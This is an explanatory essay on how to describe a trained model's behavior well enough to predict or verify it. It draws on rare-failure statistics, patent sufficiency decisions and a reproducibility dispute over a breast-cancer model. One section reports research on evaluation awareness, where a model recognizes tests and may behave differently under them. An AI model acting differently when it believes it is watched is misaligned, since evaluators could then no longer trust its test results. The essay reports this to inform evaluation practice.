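# What counts as an adequate description of a trained model's behavior

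## What a description of a trained model has to achieve

A trained model is a computer program that gets its behavior from a large set of numbers, its weights. An optimization procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the program's output fits a body of data. Chatbots, image classifiers and software agents that write code all work this way. Nobody can tell what such a program will do by looking at its weights, and people who need to know how a model behaves but did not build it depend on a description of it.

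Four kinds of institution have set standards for describing a trained model. Patent law requires inventors to teach the public how to make and use an invention in return for a temporary exclusive right. Scientists ask for enough data, code and detail about methods for other researchers to obtain the reported result. AI developers publish model cards and system cards to tell customers and the public what a model is for, how it scored in tests and where its limits lie. Regulators require documents so that they can hold developers to their legal duties about risk. Each standard should be judged first by its own purpose. For example, a patent that teaches readers to build a fault detector can do its job without stating how often the detector misfires.

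Safety places a different demand on a description. Safety-relevant behavior is anything a model does that could cause serious harm, such as giving dangerous help, deceiving users or acting without authorization, and how often it does so. An outsider, meaning anyone who did not build the model, may want to predict that behavior by stating in advance what the model will do, or how often, under given conditions. An outsider may also want to verify a claim about the behavior, which means checking it without relying on the word of whoever made it. Information about a model can easily support one of these aims without the other. An honest table of failure rates from a developer's private logs might let a reader predict well but not verify any claim. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights lets anyone who holds the file confirm that it is the one the developer released, but it is no help in predicting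 what the model will do.

### Why source code reveals so little

*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits everything needed to train and run a small language model into 200 lines of Python. "Everything else is just efficiency", Karpathy writes. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the post, the model has 4,192 weights and learns from 32,000 personal names in 1,000 training steps. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next character, falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. The starting loss is the natural logarithm of 27, which is equivalent to guessing at random among the 27 available symbols (26 letters and a marker). The final loss is equivalent to choosing among roughly 11 equally likely symbols.

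Whatever the program has learned about names is in those 4,192 numbers. The same 200 lines of code, trained on a list of towns instead, will produce invented town names. A reader who had only the code could not tell the two models apart.

The weights themselves may become readable. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms in full, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more hopeful about the older aim. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that only about 2–4% of neuron responses remain unexplained, whereas a 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata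 offers this as a working hypothesis, and even if it holds, knowing that one neuron responds to the Titanic is still far from knowing how often the whole network will help somebody make a poison.

### Behavior belongs to a situation

A snapshot is one exact version of a model's weights. A product name may cover several snapshots over time, and a customer may not notice when one replaces another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the most capable AI systems, describes how such changes cause problems for evaluators. Model updates arrive in the middle of a test and invalidate the earlier results, and overloaded providers substitute weaker models, or quantized ones (with weights rounded to save computation), without disclosing it.

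A model's behavior depends on more than which snapshot is used. The same weights respond differently to different inputs, and usually to the same input on different occasions, because the program draws its output partly at random. Behavior also depends on the developer's standing instructions, the filters that block some requests, and the tools available to the model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes systems that browse the internet, write and run code, and collaborate with other agents. A command to delete a company's files is only text when a chatbot prints it, but it deletes the files when the same snapshot runs it on the company's computers.

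A description can at best give the probability of a behavior in a particular situation. For a snapshot *w*, input *x* and surroundings *s*, the probability of behavior *B* is P(*B* | *w*, *x*, *s*). A failure rate "of the model" averages these probabilities over a population of inputs and surroundings, so it has no definite meaning unless that population is specified.

### Recipe, artifact, measurement, forecast

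A description may give a recipe for making the model. Karpathy's file and the list of names together form a complete recipe, which anyone with a laptop can follow. Very few organizations could afford to follow a complete recipe for the largest models. Anyone who follows a recipe must still test the resulting model to learn how it behaves, and a run that starts from different random numbers ends in a different snapshot.

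An outsider who has the file of weights can run any test on exactly the snapshot in question. But the file does not include the filters and instructions that the developer uses in its own product, or the requests that real users send.

Measurements record what the model did on chosen inputs. Most come from evaluations, which are tests with fixed inputs and a scoring rule. A forecast describes how the model will behave in future use, and it is the only kind of description that directly helps someone decide whether to rely on the model next month. Readers often treat a measurement as a forecast, but this assumes that future use will resemble the test, and that assumption needs its own argument.

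Measurements also differ in whether they target capabilities or propensities. A capability is what a model can do when pushed to its best, and a propensity is what it tends to do when left to act. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Whether it does try is a separate question. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested for four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance.

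Measuring a dangerous capability and measuring a propensity call for nearly opposite tests. An evaluator measuring a dangerous capability wants the safeguards off, and may ask the developer for a "helpful-only" variant that seldom refuses, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. Even then, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst result an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. To measure a propensity, the evaluator keeps the safeguards on and everything else as in ordinary use. A bare report that a model solved 2% of a set of dangerous chemistry problems is ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to solve the rest or may have refused to.

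### What a clean test proves

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure. How high could the true failure rate *p* still be? The chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Set that chance to 5%, take logarithms, and use the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small:

*n* × *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, because a technique with no complications so far may still be unsafe.

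After 100,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in the OpenAI study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, reran about 100,000 public conversations with each of five models. They report that a failure with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. Over 10 million uses, that rate would produce about 300 failures. The true rate may be zero, but a clean test of this size cannot rule out 300 failures. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, an evaluator would need 30 million clean trials.

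*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. If a model passes all 1,000 queries in a test, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, or three million failures per billion queries.

Jones and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the probability that each test query succeeds, instead of recording only a yes or no. A request that the model nearly always refuses may still succeed once in a thousand attempts. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above it. Extending the line gives the probability to expect from the most dangerous query in a much larger set. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the method was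 within a factor of ten of the true risk for 86% of the misuse cases. With only ten data points, chance can greatly affect the fit, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the method makes forecasts that later events can show to be wrong.

Any such number also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of uses to get the expected number of incidents. In its tests, the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Gemma produced essentially none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases. Counting gibberish as a safety failure would add about 610,000 incidents per 10 million uses to GPT-OSS's total and almost nothing to Gemma's.

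### When the test is unlike the use

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the same population as real use. Both assumptions can easily fail. The gibberish study took 9,000 outputs from each model, but from only 90 prompts. The outputs are good evidence about how each model responds to those prompts, but as a sample of what users might type, *n* is only 90.

Making the test resemble real use is harder than running enough trials. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind missing from the test, and the model fails in 1% of those. Ten million uses would then produce 1,000 failures, more than three times what the bound allowed, even though the model really did pass all 100,000 trials. Such shifts can come from attackers who craft inputs to defeat the safeguards, or arise without anyone intending harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*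 (2026) warns that either sort can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. Sheahan and Carroll could measure the effect because they had OpenAI's private usage data to compare with their public conversations, which were mostly short chats and dated from 2023 and 2024. For the six kinds of misbehavior most tied to agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

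A model can also behave differently in tests than in use because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because of the test, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. It is less clear whether this distinction affects behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Running more trials does not help, because tests that the model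 recognizes may only show how it behaves when it recognizes a test.

### Who is looking, and with what access

Outsiders differ enormously in what they can see, and a claim that one of them could check may be beyond another.

| Outsider | What they have | What they can check for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Public reader | Published documents | Whether the documents are consistent |
| User with query access | Answers to inputs of their choice | The behavior of whatever snapshot the provider serves that day |
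| Holder of the weights | The model, internals included | Any test on that snapshot, outside the developer's own surroundings |
| Regulator | Documents and access that the law lets it demand | Compliance, as far as its powers and expertise reach |
| Investigator on the developer's premises | Whatever the developer agrees to show, such as logs, staff or unreleased models | Claims that rest on confidential evidence, within the agreed terms |

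Evaluators call query access black-box access. White-box access also includes the model's weights and internal activity, while grey-box access includes only some internal signals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that querying alone gives limited confidence, because no sample covers the vast space of possible inputs and the results depend on the evaluator's skill at drawing a behavior out. Grey-box access can include the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, which Jones and colleagues use for most of their forecasts. Without these probabilities, an evaluator has to estimate how likely a rare output is by repeating the same query many times.

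Full access to the weights does not include records of real use, which developers generally cannot share because the conversations are private. Besides access, verification requires specific claims. Brundage and colleagues observe that third parties mostly measure models and seldom verify claims, partly because companies have not made claims specific enough to verify.

To use the claim "the model gave no dangerous help in 100,000 tests", an outsider has to know which snapshot was tested and whether it is the one now in service. They also need to know what the inputs were and which instructions, tools and safeguards were in place. The claim should give the rate of dangerous help with its uncertainty, which for this result means an upper bound of 0.003%, not zero. Finally, the outsider needs to know who, other than the developer, could rerun the tests or inspect the records.

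## Patents: the waste-pit camera and the anomaly detector

Patent offices were judging technical descriptions long before anyone trained a neural network. They do so to enforce a bargain in which an inventor discloses an invention in return for a temporary exclusive right. Others can learn from the published invention at once and use it freely when the right expires. According to WIPO's *Further Study on the Sufficiency of Disclosure (Part I)* (2022), a survey of national practice by the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishing inventions should spread technical knowledge and keep companies from repeating each other's research.

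A patent's claims are numbered sentences that define what the owner controls. Its description, which American lawyers call the specification, explains the invention. Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires a disclosure clear and complete enough for a "person skilled in the art" to carry out the invention. European lawyers call this requirement sufficiency of disclosure, and its American counterpart is enablement. The skilled person is a legal fiction, an ordinary practitioner who knows what everyone in the field knows and who may have to experiment a little, but not unduly. The test applies as of the filing date, so an applicant cannot repair a thin description with knowledge gained later.

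An applicant therefore has to supply a recipe. How complete it must be depends on how much the claims cover.

### The waste pit

Waste incinerators burn household garbage, sludge, pruned branches and crushed bulky waste, which give off very different amounts of heat. The waste lies mixed in a pit, and human operators traditionally judge its composition by eye. Ebara Environmental Plant, a Japanese company, patented a device that estimates the composition from camera images. The claim covered three pieces of software. The first generates training data associated with images of waste in a pit, the second trains a model on that data, and the third feeds data from a new image into the model to obtain "a value representing composition of the waste".

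The Swiss company Hitachi Zosen Inova challenged the patent. The European Patent Office (EPO) rejected the challenge in 2023, but its Boards of Appeal overturned that decision and revoked the patent on 13 November 2025 (*T 0048/24*).

The board went through the claim term by term and found nearly every term open. "Data of" an image could mean the raw picture, features extracted from it, or just an average color tone. The "value" could be an index of flammability, the density of the waste, its water content or the heat it gives off. It could even be a warning, as Hitachi Zosen Inova suggested, that the pit holds something that should not go into the incinerator. As for the model, Ebara had given the relation

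*y* = *f*(*x*, θ),

where *x* is the input, *y* the output and θ the internal parameters that training adjusts. This formula fits virtually any machine learning method. It fits Karpathy's name generator, with the preceding letters as *x*, the probabilities of the next letter as *y* and the 4,192 weights as θ. Ebara had added a list of well-known techniques, which the board considered almost arbitrary.

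The claim didn't specify a level of accuracy either. Ebara argued that any estimate better than an arbitrary one was enough. The board agreed that the claim covered coarse sorting of waste into high, medium and low calorific value, about as reliable as a human operator's sorting. But it also covered much finer estimates, and one of Ebara's figures showed a flammability index in steps of 1%.

Despite this breadth, the description contained no worked example. Ebara had not paired a specific kind of image data with a specific value, explained how to build and train even one model, or reported how accurate a trained model had been. European law does not strictly require an example if the skilled person can find at least one way to carry out the invention from the rest of the patent and common knowledge. But the board observed that an example could have shown in this case that the invention worked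 at all and what accuracy to expect.

Suppose a reader considers five kinds of image data, six kinds of output value and eight families of model. The reader has to build, train and test a model for each of the 240 combinations, before trying different settings within a family. The board called the actual task a "comprehensive research programme". It found the burden undue because Ebara gave readers no guidance on which combination to start with, and had mostly stated the result it wanted, a model that gives the correct output for a new input. Neither the breadth of the claim nor the effort of training a model would have been enough by itself.

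Five weeks before the decision, Ebara submitted Annex 1, which contained much of what the patent lacked: typical images for the three calorific labels, statistics on the training data, the algorithm and learning process, and an evaluation of the trained model's accuracy. Ebara argued that a skilled person would have known all along how to automate the operators' sorting, because convolutional neural networks (a standard type for images) were already known to recognize objects well. The board accepted that Annex 1 showed one way to make the invention work, but the details were not in the patent and not all of them were common knowledge. Even a patent that contained them would have failed, because a method for three coarse labels does not explain how to reach steps of 1% or how to estimate water content.

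Annex 1 contains far more information about how Ebara's model behaves than the patent does. For the legal question, however, the annex mattered only as evidence of one case among the many that the patent claim covers.

Ebara also offered narrower versions of the claim. One added that the waste was "piled" in the pit, and another that the training data could come from the plant's operating history. Neither specified which inputs, models and outputs to combine, and the board rejected them.

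### The missing patients

An earlier applicant described its network more specifically and still failed. ARC Seibersdorf Research, an Austrian company, tried to patent a way to measure cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps in a given time. A sensor records the blood pressure curve at the edge of the circulation, for instance at the wrist. A neural network converts this curve into the equivalent pressure curve in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, and a further calculation gives the cardiac output. The patent firm Maucher Jenkins notes in *The misunderstood classic* that the description suggested a fully connected feedforward network and backpropagation, the standard training method.

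The applicant wrote only that the training data should cover a broad range of patients of different age, sex, build and state of health. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0161/18* (2020) records that the applicant did not disclose which input data were suitable for training, or even one suitable data set. A skilled person therefore could not repeat the training or carry out the invention.

The board also objected that the method was not inventive. ARC Seibersdorf claimed that its network gave a precise result because it accounted for how pressure waves resonate between the aorta and the edge of the body. The board was not convinced because the application contained no details of training that would adapt the network to this task. Stating that a network's weights "are determined by learning" adds nothing beyond calling it a neural network. Without the training details, the applicant could not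 rely on the precision as an improvement over older methods, and a 2001 conference paper had already used a neural network for the same transformation.

These cases do not establish a rule that every patent on a trained model must disclose its data. Hitachi Zosen Inova argued for something close to such a rule in the waste-pit case, citing the aortic-pressure decision and a later one on furnace linings, T 1669/21, but the board refused to derive general criteria from either. The reasoning in the aortic case was too brief to show what information had been missing and why it mattered, partly because the applicant never answered the objection. The furnace case illustrated a "glaring gap" between a broad claim and a thin description. Reddie & Grose's *More guidance from EPO on sufficiency requirements for AI patent applications* also cautions that the furnace case is too extreme to help locate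 the boundary between sufficient and insufficient disclosure.

The board added that its reasoning about the waste pit did not imply universal criteria either. It saw no reason to treat machine learning differently from other fields. It explained that a fixed list would not work because a skilled reader may be able to work out what model is needed from clearly defined inputs and outputs, or what a clearly defined model is suitable for. Leaving out a given detail can therefore invalidate one patent without affecting another. As a result, an outsider reading a valid European patent on a trained model cannot count on finding the training data, the architecture or an accuracy figure in it.

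### Claiming by function

In the United States, section 112(a) of the patent statute requires a specification that enables a skilled person to make and use the invention. Examiners and courts weigh eight factors, named after the 1988 case *In re Wands*, to decide whether this would take more than reasonable experimentation. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024), from the US Patent and Trademark Office, lists them:

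- how much the claims cover
- what kind of invention it is
- what the field already knew (the "prior art")
- how skilled an ordinary practitioner is
- how predictable the field is
- how much direction the inventor gives
- whether there are working examples
- how much experimentation a reader would need

The current guidelines are based on *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), a Supreme Court case about antibodies. Amgen had found antibodies that attach to a protein called PCSK9 and stop it from binding to a cholesterol receptor. It disclosed the exact amino acid sequences of 26 of them but claimed every antibody that does the same thing, which according to the evidence meant millions. To find another one, a reader had to make candidates and screen each of them. The court unanimously held the claims invalid, writing that "the more one claims, the more one must enable." A few examples may be enough if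 the inventor also identifies some general quality that makes the whole class fit for its purpose. The USPTO applies the decision to all fields of technology.

Patents on trained models, like Amgen's, often define a class by what its members do, as in "a model that estimates the composition of waste." The nearest counterpart to an amino acid sequence would be a list of weights, which no claim in these cases contained. A specification that disclosed only a method of training candidates and keeping whichever performed well would resemble the one in *Baxalta v. Genentech* (2023). The patent owner in that case had disclosed 11 antibodies and a screening method, and the appeals court called such random trial and error unreasonable experimentation.

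Claiming a specific level of performance can raise the burden further. In *Medytox v. Galderma* (2023), the claim covered a botulinum toxin treatment with a response rate of at least 50%, which the court read as a range up to 100%. The patent office's appeal board had found that a skilled reader could not achieve a response rate above 62% without undue experimentation, and the claim failed.

### The anomaly detector and its eighteen gaps

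That appeal board, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, also hears appeals from applicants whose claims an examiner has rejected. One of its fullest treatments of enablement for machine learning is *Ex parte Lev* (June 2024), which the law firm Sterne Kessler analyzed in a March 2026 article. Guy Lev and two co-inventors had applied for a patent on finding anomalies in data without labeled examples. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, produces artificial data, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish it from real data.

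The examiner listed 18 items that the specification lacked. Sterne Kessler names six of them:

| Missing item | What it would tell a reader |
|---|---|
| Loss functions | How training scores the networks' errors |
| Pseudocode | The steps of the program in outline |
| Parameters, weights or coefficients | The numbers inside the networks |
| Architecture layout | How the parts of the networks connect |
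| Unlabeled data | What the networks learn from |
| Convergence and stability analysis | Whether training settles on a result |

The inventors replied that only their new way of manipulating data needed a description, and that a reader could treat the networks as a "black box". The board counted in their favor that skill in the field was high and that a Google Scholar search for such networks returned more than 10,000 results, but it upheld the rejection. The inventors' own specification called the task "extremely complex" and included no working example. A reader could learn from the literature what an adversarial network is, but not how to set one up for this purpose.

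"Black box" has two meanings here. For Lev and the co-inventors, it was a component that readers could obtain elsewhere and need not look into. In AI safety, it usually means a network whose outputs nobody can explain, even with every weight in view. The board rejected the first kind of black box but did not require the inventors to explain the network's outputs. If they had supplied all six items in the table, a competitor could have built the detector and still not known which anomalies it would miss.

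Sterne Kessler suggests that the 18 items are essentially a checklist of what examiners and the board may expect, but a later decision makes that doubtful as a general rule. On 29 January 2026, in *Ex parte Husain*, the board reversed an examiner who had demanded much the same things. The application, from the company SparkCognition, described underwater devices that use machine learning to turn sonar signals into images. According to Solve Intelligence's *PTAB Case Studies of AI Disclosure Requirements*, the examiner objected that the application did not specify the type of model, the number of layers or any training step. The board answered that more than 35 paragraphs on generating and training various models were enough for a skilled person to choose a suitable one. The lack of working examples did not settle the matter either, because the patent office's manual forbids examiners to reject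 a claim for that reason alone.

The American board explained that algorithm-level detail is not always necessary, particularly when the claim sets no level of performance, such as a certain reduction in sonar interference. The European board reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Ebara's claim, which also gave no accuracy. It read the claim as covering everything from coarse labels to steps of 1%, and it wanted a description that covered that whole range. In the American cases, Medytox had to enable the figure it promised, while SparkCognition could describe less because it promised none. This gives applicants an incentive to leave out of their claims the number that a user of the device would most want.

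### Showing that the inventor had it

Section 112(a) also requires a written description, meaning that the specification must show that the inventor possessed the claimed invention at filing. This requirement was also at issue in *Husain*, and Sterne Kessler compares two 2021 decisions that show the range of its application.

The claims in *Ex parte Kirti* included a model trained on a subset of users to determine who belongs to a certain group. The examiner wanted the algorithm disclosed, but the board accepted a description of the type of model, the training method, the training inputs and the desired outputs, because a skilled person could pick a neural network or a linear regression and train it in the usual way. In *Ex parte Allen*, the invention extracted medications from patient records and used a scoring rubric to decide which ones to remove from the patient's medication list. The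 specification did not explain how to compute or compare the scores, and stated that their weights might come from an expert or from machine learning, "or the like". The board found this inadequate because the scoring was the inventive part.

A patent applicant may describe conventional training briefly but has to explain whatever is new in detail. This makes sense for identifying what the inventor contributed, but it can leave out details that matter for safety. The conventional part of a medical system can be what harms a patient, for example when a standard language model misses a drug in the record, and a patent may legitimately describe that part in one sentence.

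Applicants who rely on the reader's skill also take a risk. In *Husain*, the board accepted SparkCognition's argument that skilled people already knew certain aspects of the invention, but then encouraged the examiner to consider the same statements when judging whether the invention was new and non-obvious.

### Does opacity strain the bargain?

Legal scholars disagree about whether trained models pose a serious problem for patent law. Those who see no serious problem can point out that the law has never required inventors to understand why their inventions work. Examiners seldom reject claims for lack of enablement, and courts seldom invalidate patents for it. The enablement requirement mainly keeps inventors from claiming more than they disclosed, and on this view it can do that for AI as it does for drugs or glue. Stricter rules would make applications more expensive, and inventors might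 respond by demanding broader claims or keeping their methods secret. The public would gain little, because engineers rarely turn to patents for technical information and a scientific article normally contains far more detail.

Sterne Kessler sees a "direct tension" between opaque networks and the duty to disclose. An inventor can explain a traditional electronic invention by its circuits and switches, but a network's behavior comes from data that may be private, enormous or hard to characterize. Ebrahim, in *Patenting Deep Learning*, also finds that deep learning strains the disclosure and possession requirements, and links this problem to overbroad method claims.

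The decisions support the first view as far as the law goes. Ebara, ARC Seibersdorf and Lev all lost because they left out things an engineer could have written down, such as a data set or a loss function. No applicant lost because a network could not be explained. But the second group's worry remains, because the enablement requirement can be met for opaque models without any account of the opaque part.

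### Depositing the thing itself

Patent law has dealt before with inventions that words cannot convey. A microbiologist may isolate a microorganism from soil, mutate it and select a useful strain. Even if the inventor records the steps carefully, a reader who starts with different soil may never obtain the same strain. Most patent laws therefore let the inventor deposit the living material with an authorized collection, and count the deposit as part of the description where words are not enough.

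According to WIPO, a single deposit with a recognized collection is valid in all member countries of the Budapest Treaty of 1977, and the collection keeps it for at least 30 years. Many laws entitle anyone who asks to a sample once the patent office has published the application. Some of these laws allow the recipient to use the sample only for experiments and forbid passing it on while the application or patent is in force. In some countries, the applicant can restrict access to an independent expert. In many countries, the inventor must still describe the material's properties in words. Patent offices can obtain samples too, but they usually have no facilities for examining them.

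Several lawyers have proposed the same treatment for AI. JD Supra's *Enabling AI-Assisted Inventions and the Black-Box Problem* suggests that a requirement like the one for biological samples could solve the problem of inventions made with the help of hard-to-reproduce AI systems. Mondaq's *Training data in patent specifications* discusses a depository for training data. An applicant who used a public data set can simply name it, but this doesn't work for privately collected data.

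After a public consultation that drew 92 responses, the British government undertook to work with others on the feasibility, costs and benefits of a deposit system for training data, according to the UK IPO's *Government response to call for views on artificial intelligence and intellectual property* (2021). Some respondents wanted a way to file large amounts of information with their applications, while others thought it unnecessary. Respondents also raised the possibility of specifying a network's connection weights, according to Bird & Bird's *Call for Views on AI and IP*, though there was general agreement that the existing law of sufficiency was adequate.

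If Ebara deposited its training images, an outsider could repeat the training or look for kinds of waste that the images do not include. A deposit of the weights would let the outsider test the model on a thousand new pictures and count the errors, which would check its behavior without relying on Ebara's word. A rule that allows samples for experiments seems well suited to this kind of test. Access through an independent expert might also suit a model that is too dangerous or too valuable to give to everyone who asks.

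However, a deposit helps the applicant only where a written description cannot enable the claimed invention. A written description can usually enable a claim to any model that performs a certain function, because a skilled reader can train a different model that performs it too. A deposit of weights would be necessary only if the applicant claimed one particular model, and few applicants would want such a narrow right. A deposit would not save a broad claim either. Ebara could have deposited the model from Annex 1 on the day it filed, and the board's objection would still have stood, because nobody could learn from a model that sorts waste into three classes how to build the other models claimed.

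### What a sufficient patent leaves open

If a patent passes all these tests, a competitor can be confident that a skilled person could, at the filing date, have built working versions of the invention across the range of the claim. The claimed function determines what counts as working. In the waste-pit case, the board agreed with Ebara that individual outliers and exceptions do not make a disclosure insufficient. That rule is fair for deciding whether a patent teaches an invention, but a safety assessment may depend entirely on the outliers.

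Two waste cameras could each label 95% of new images correctly but make different mistakes. One might confuse medium-calorific with low-calorific waste, which makes the furnace burn a little less efficiently. The other might sometimes label images containing gas cylinders as ordinary garbage. The same patent could describe both cameras equally well, even if it reported the accuracy. Similarly, a patent might claim a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests. A version that refuses 99.9% of them would surely perform the claimed function, but it would still answer 10,000 out of ten million.

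Patents are also weak evidence about the performance they do report. Under the manual that the board cited in *Husain*, an examiner may not reject a claim for lack of enablement solely because the application has no working examples or no evidence that the invention works. American applicants may include "prophetic" examples, which describe experiments that nobody has carried out. Examiners generally accept the specification's statements as true unless they have a reason to doubt them.

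Rivals check patent descriptions more closely than examiners do. *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*, an article in epi Information, the journal of Europe's patent attorneys, notes that third parties often have the specific expertise to spot gaps that examiners miss, and that patents are sometimes granted with no relevant disclosure on a critical component. Hitachi Zosen Inova had that expertise and a commercial reason to use it. But an opponent can only win a ruling that the description does not support the claim. It gains no access to the model, and the ruling contains no measurement of how the model behaves.

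Finally, a patent is tied to its filing date, but the owner may retrain the model every month, add filters or connect it to new tools without changing the patent. A developer may also file no patent and keep the details secret. Even someone who follows a good patent exactly will produce a separate model. Because the same code and data can yield models that perform differently, test results from that model may not hold for the one the patent's owner sells.

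## Repeating the training: a breast-cancer model without its code

A scientific paper should let other researchers obtain the result it reports, whereas a patent only has to teach a skilled reader to build some working model. In 2020, two groups argued in *Nature* over whether a paper on a breast-cancer model had given other researchers enough information to reproduce its result.

A team led by Google Health had published the model, which looks for breast cancer in mammograms, that January. According to *Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, from UHN, the Toronto hospital network where the lead critic works, McKinney and colleagues claimed in their study that the system could outperform human radiologists. The team kept the training code private because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware".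 It maintained that its written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disagreed. The system combines three networks: the lesion, breast and case models. For each network, the critics looked for six settings needed to retrain it, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Of the 16 settings that applied across the three networks, the paper gave seven, left one unclear and omitted eight. It also omitted the settings for augmentation, the random alteration of training images, which can considerably affect performance.

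The critics wanted the code most, but also suggested partial remedies. If the code could not run outside Google, the team could publish it for people to read, along with small artificial examples. If licenses prevented the team from sharing the images, it could release the model's predictions with the correct labels, or let a few independent investigators check the analysis. The critics wrote that without such materials, the paper was "a promotion of a closed technology".

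McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. Any researcher could apply for access to the larger of the two image collections, a British database called OPTIMAM, and another group had already published results from it. The other collection belonged to an American hospital system, and Google had no right to share it. The main components of the code were already public. The team considered the rest, which moved data and coordinated training on Google's computers, to be of little scientific value.

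The team also declined to release the finished model, giving three reasons. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and releasing it without oversight could put patients at risk. The weights might reveal something about the patients in the training data. Developing medical technology also had to remain "a sustainable venture".

The addendum dealt with the complaint about settings, but the reply is weaker on the code. Privacy and licensing are good reasons to withhold images but not code, as the critics had already pointed out. The medical-device objection applies to a working model, not to the software that trains it. Readers cannot judge whether the code has little scientific value without seeing it.

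### Repeating, retraining and replicating

"Reproduce" can refer to several activities that need different materials. One is repeating an analysis, which means recomputing the reported figures from the same data. This requires no training, and the predictions and labels that the critics requested would have been enough to check the model's reported accuracy. But even repeating an analysis can fail when researchers have only a written description to follow. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes an attempt to reconstruct 28 studies that predicted deaths from one shared hospital database. For more than half of them, the reconstructed sample differed in size from the reported one by more than 25%, because the original researchers had not explained clearly which patients they included.

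Retraining means following the recipe again to obtain a new model. The missing settings and code hindered this. A retrained model that scores as well as the original shows that the recipe works, though the new model may make different mistakes.

Replicating a finding means testing the claim on new data, here from women whose images were not used in the original study. This requires access to the model but not to the details of its training. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an updated version of Google's system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system had flagged 54.1% of the cancers that emerged within 39 months of screening, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2% for the reader, a difference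 within the five-percentage-point margin the researchers had set in advance. The claim that the system can match radiologists therefore held up on new patients, although Google employees took part in the study and the model was no longer the 2020 version.

The same team then ran the system at two screening services without letting it influence anyone's care. The system gives each case a score, and a threshold determines which women it would recall for further examination. The team had set the thresholds using older images, mostly from 2016. In the first weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team adjusted the thresholds to try to bring the system within two percentage points of the human readers. The system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the readers' rate was 4.7% at both services,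 so the second service was still well outside the target.

The researchers attribute the mismatch partly to newer X-ray machines and partly to changes in the patients and in how the human readers worked. Google's team had the model's code, weights and training data but still misjudged how often the model would flag possible cancer in a new setting. An outsider with the same materials would have been unlikely to do better without recent images from those clinics.

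### Checklists and badges

Conferences and journals now use checklists to promote reproducibility. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires one with every paper. Authors state whether they give enough detail to reproduce the main results, whether they share data and code, and whether they report error bars and the computing resources they used. They may answer "no" and explain why, and they do not have to release code to be published. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 version of a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, has a similar checklist. Its 27 items include statements on whether data and code are available, and authors can satisfy these by saying that they are not.

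The Association for Computing Machinery awards separate badges for making materials available, for materials that reviewers have examined, and for results that another team has obtained, with one badge for using the original materials and another for working without them. Journals have their own versions. *Globaltest confidence regions and their application to ridge regression*, a statistics article, carries one badge for open data and another for "Reproducible Research", with a note that its results could be fully reproduced. The second badge is good evidence that the published analysis can be repeated, but it doesn't show how a model trained a second time would behave.

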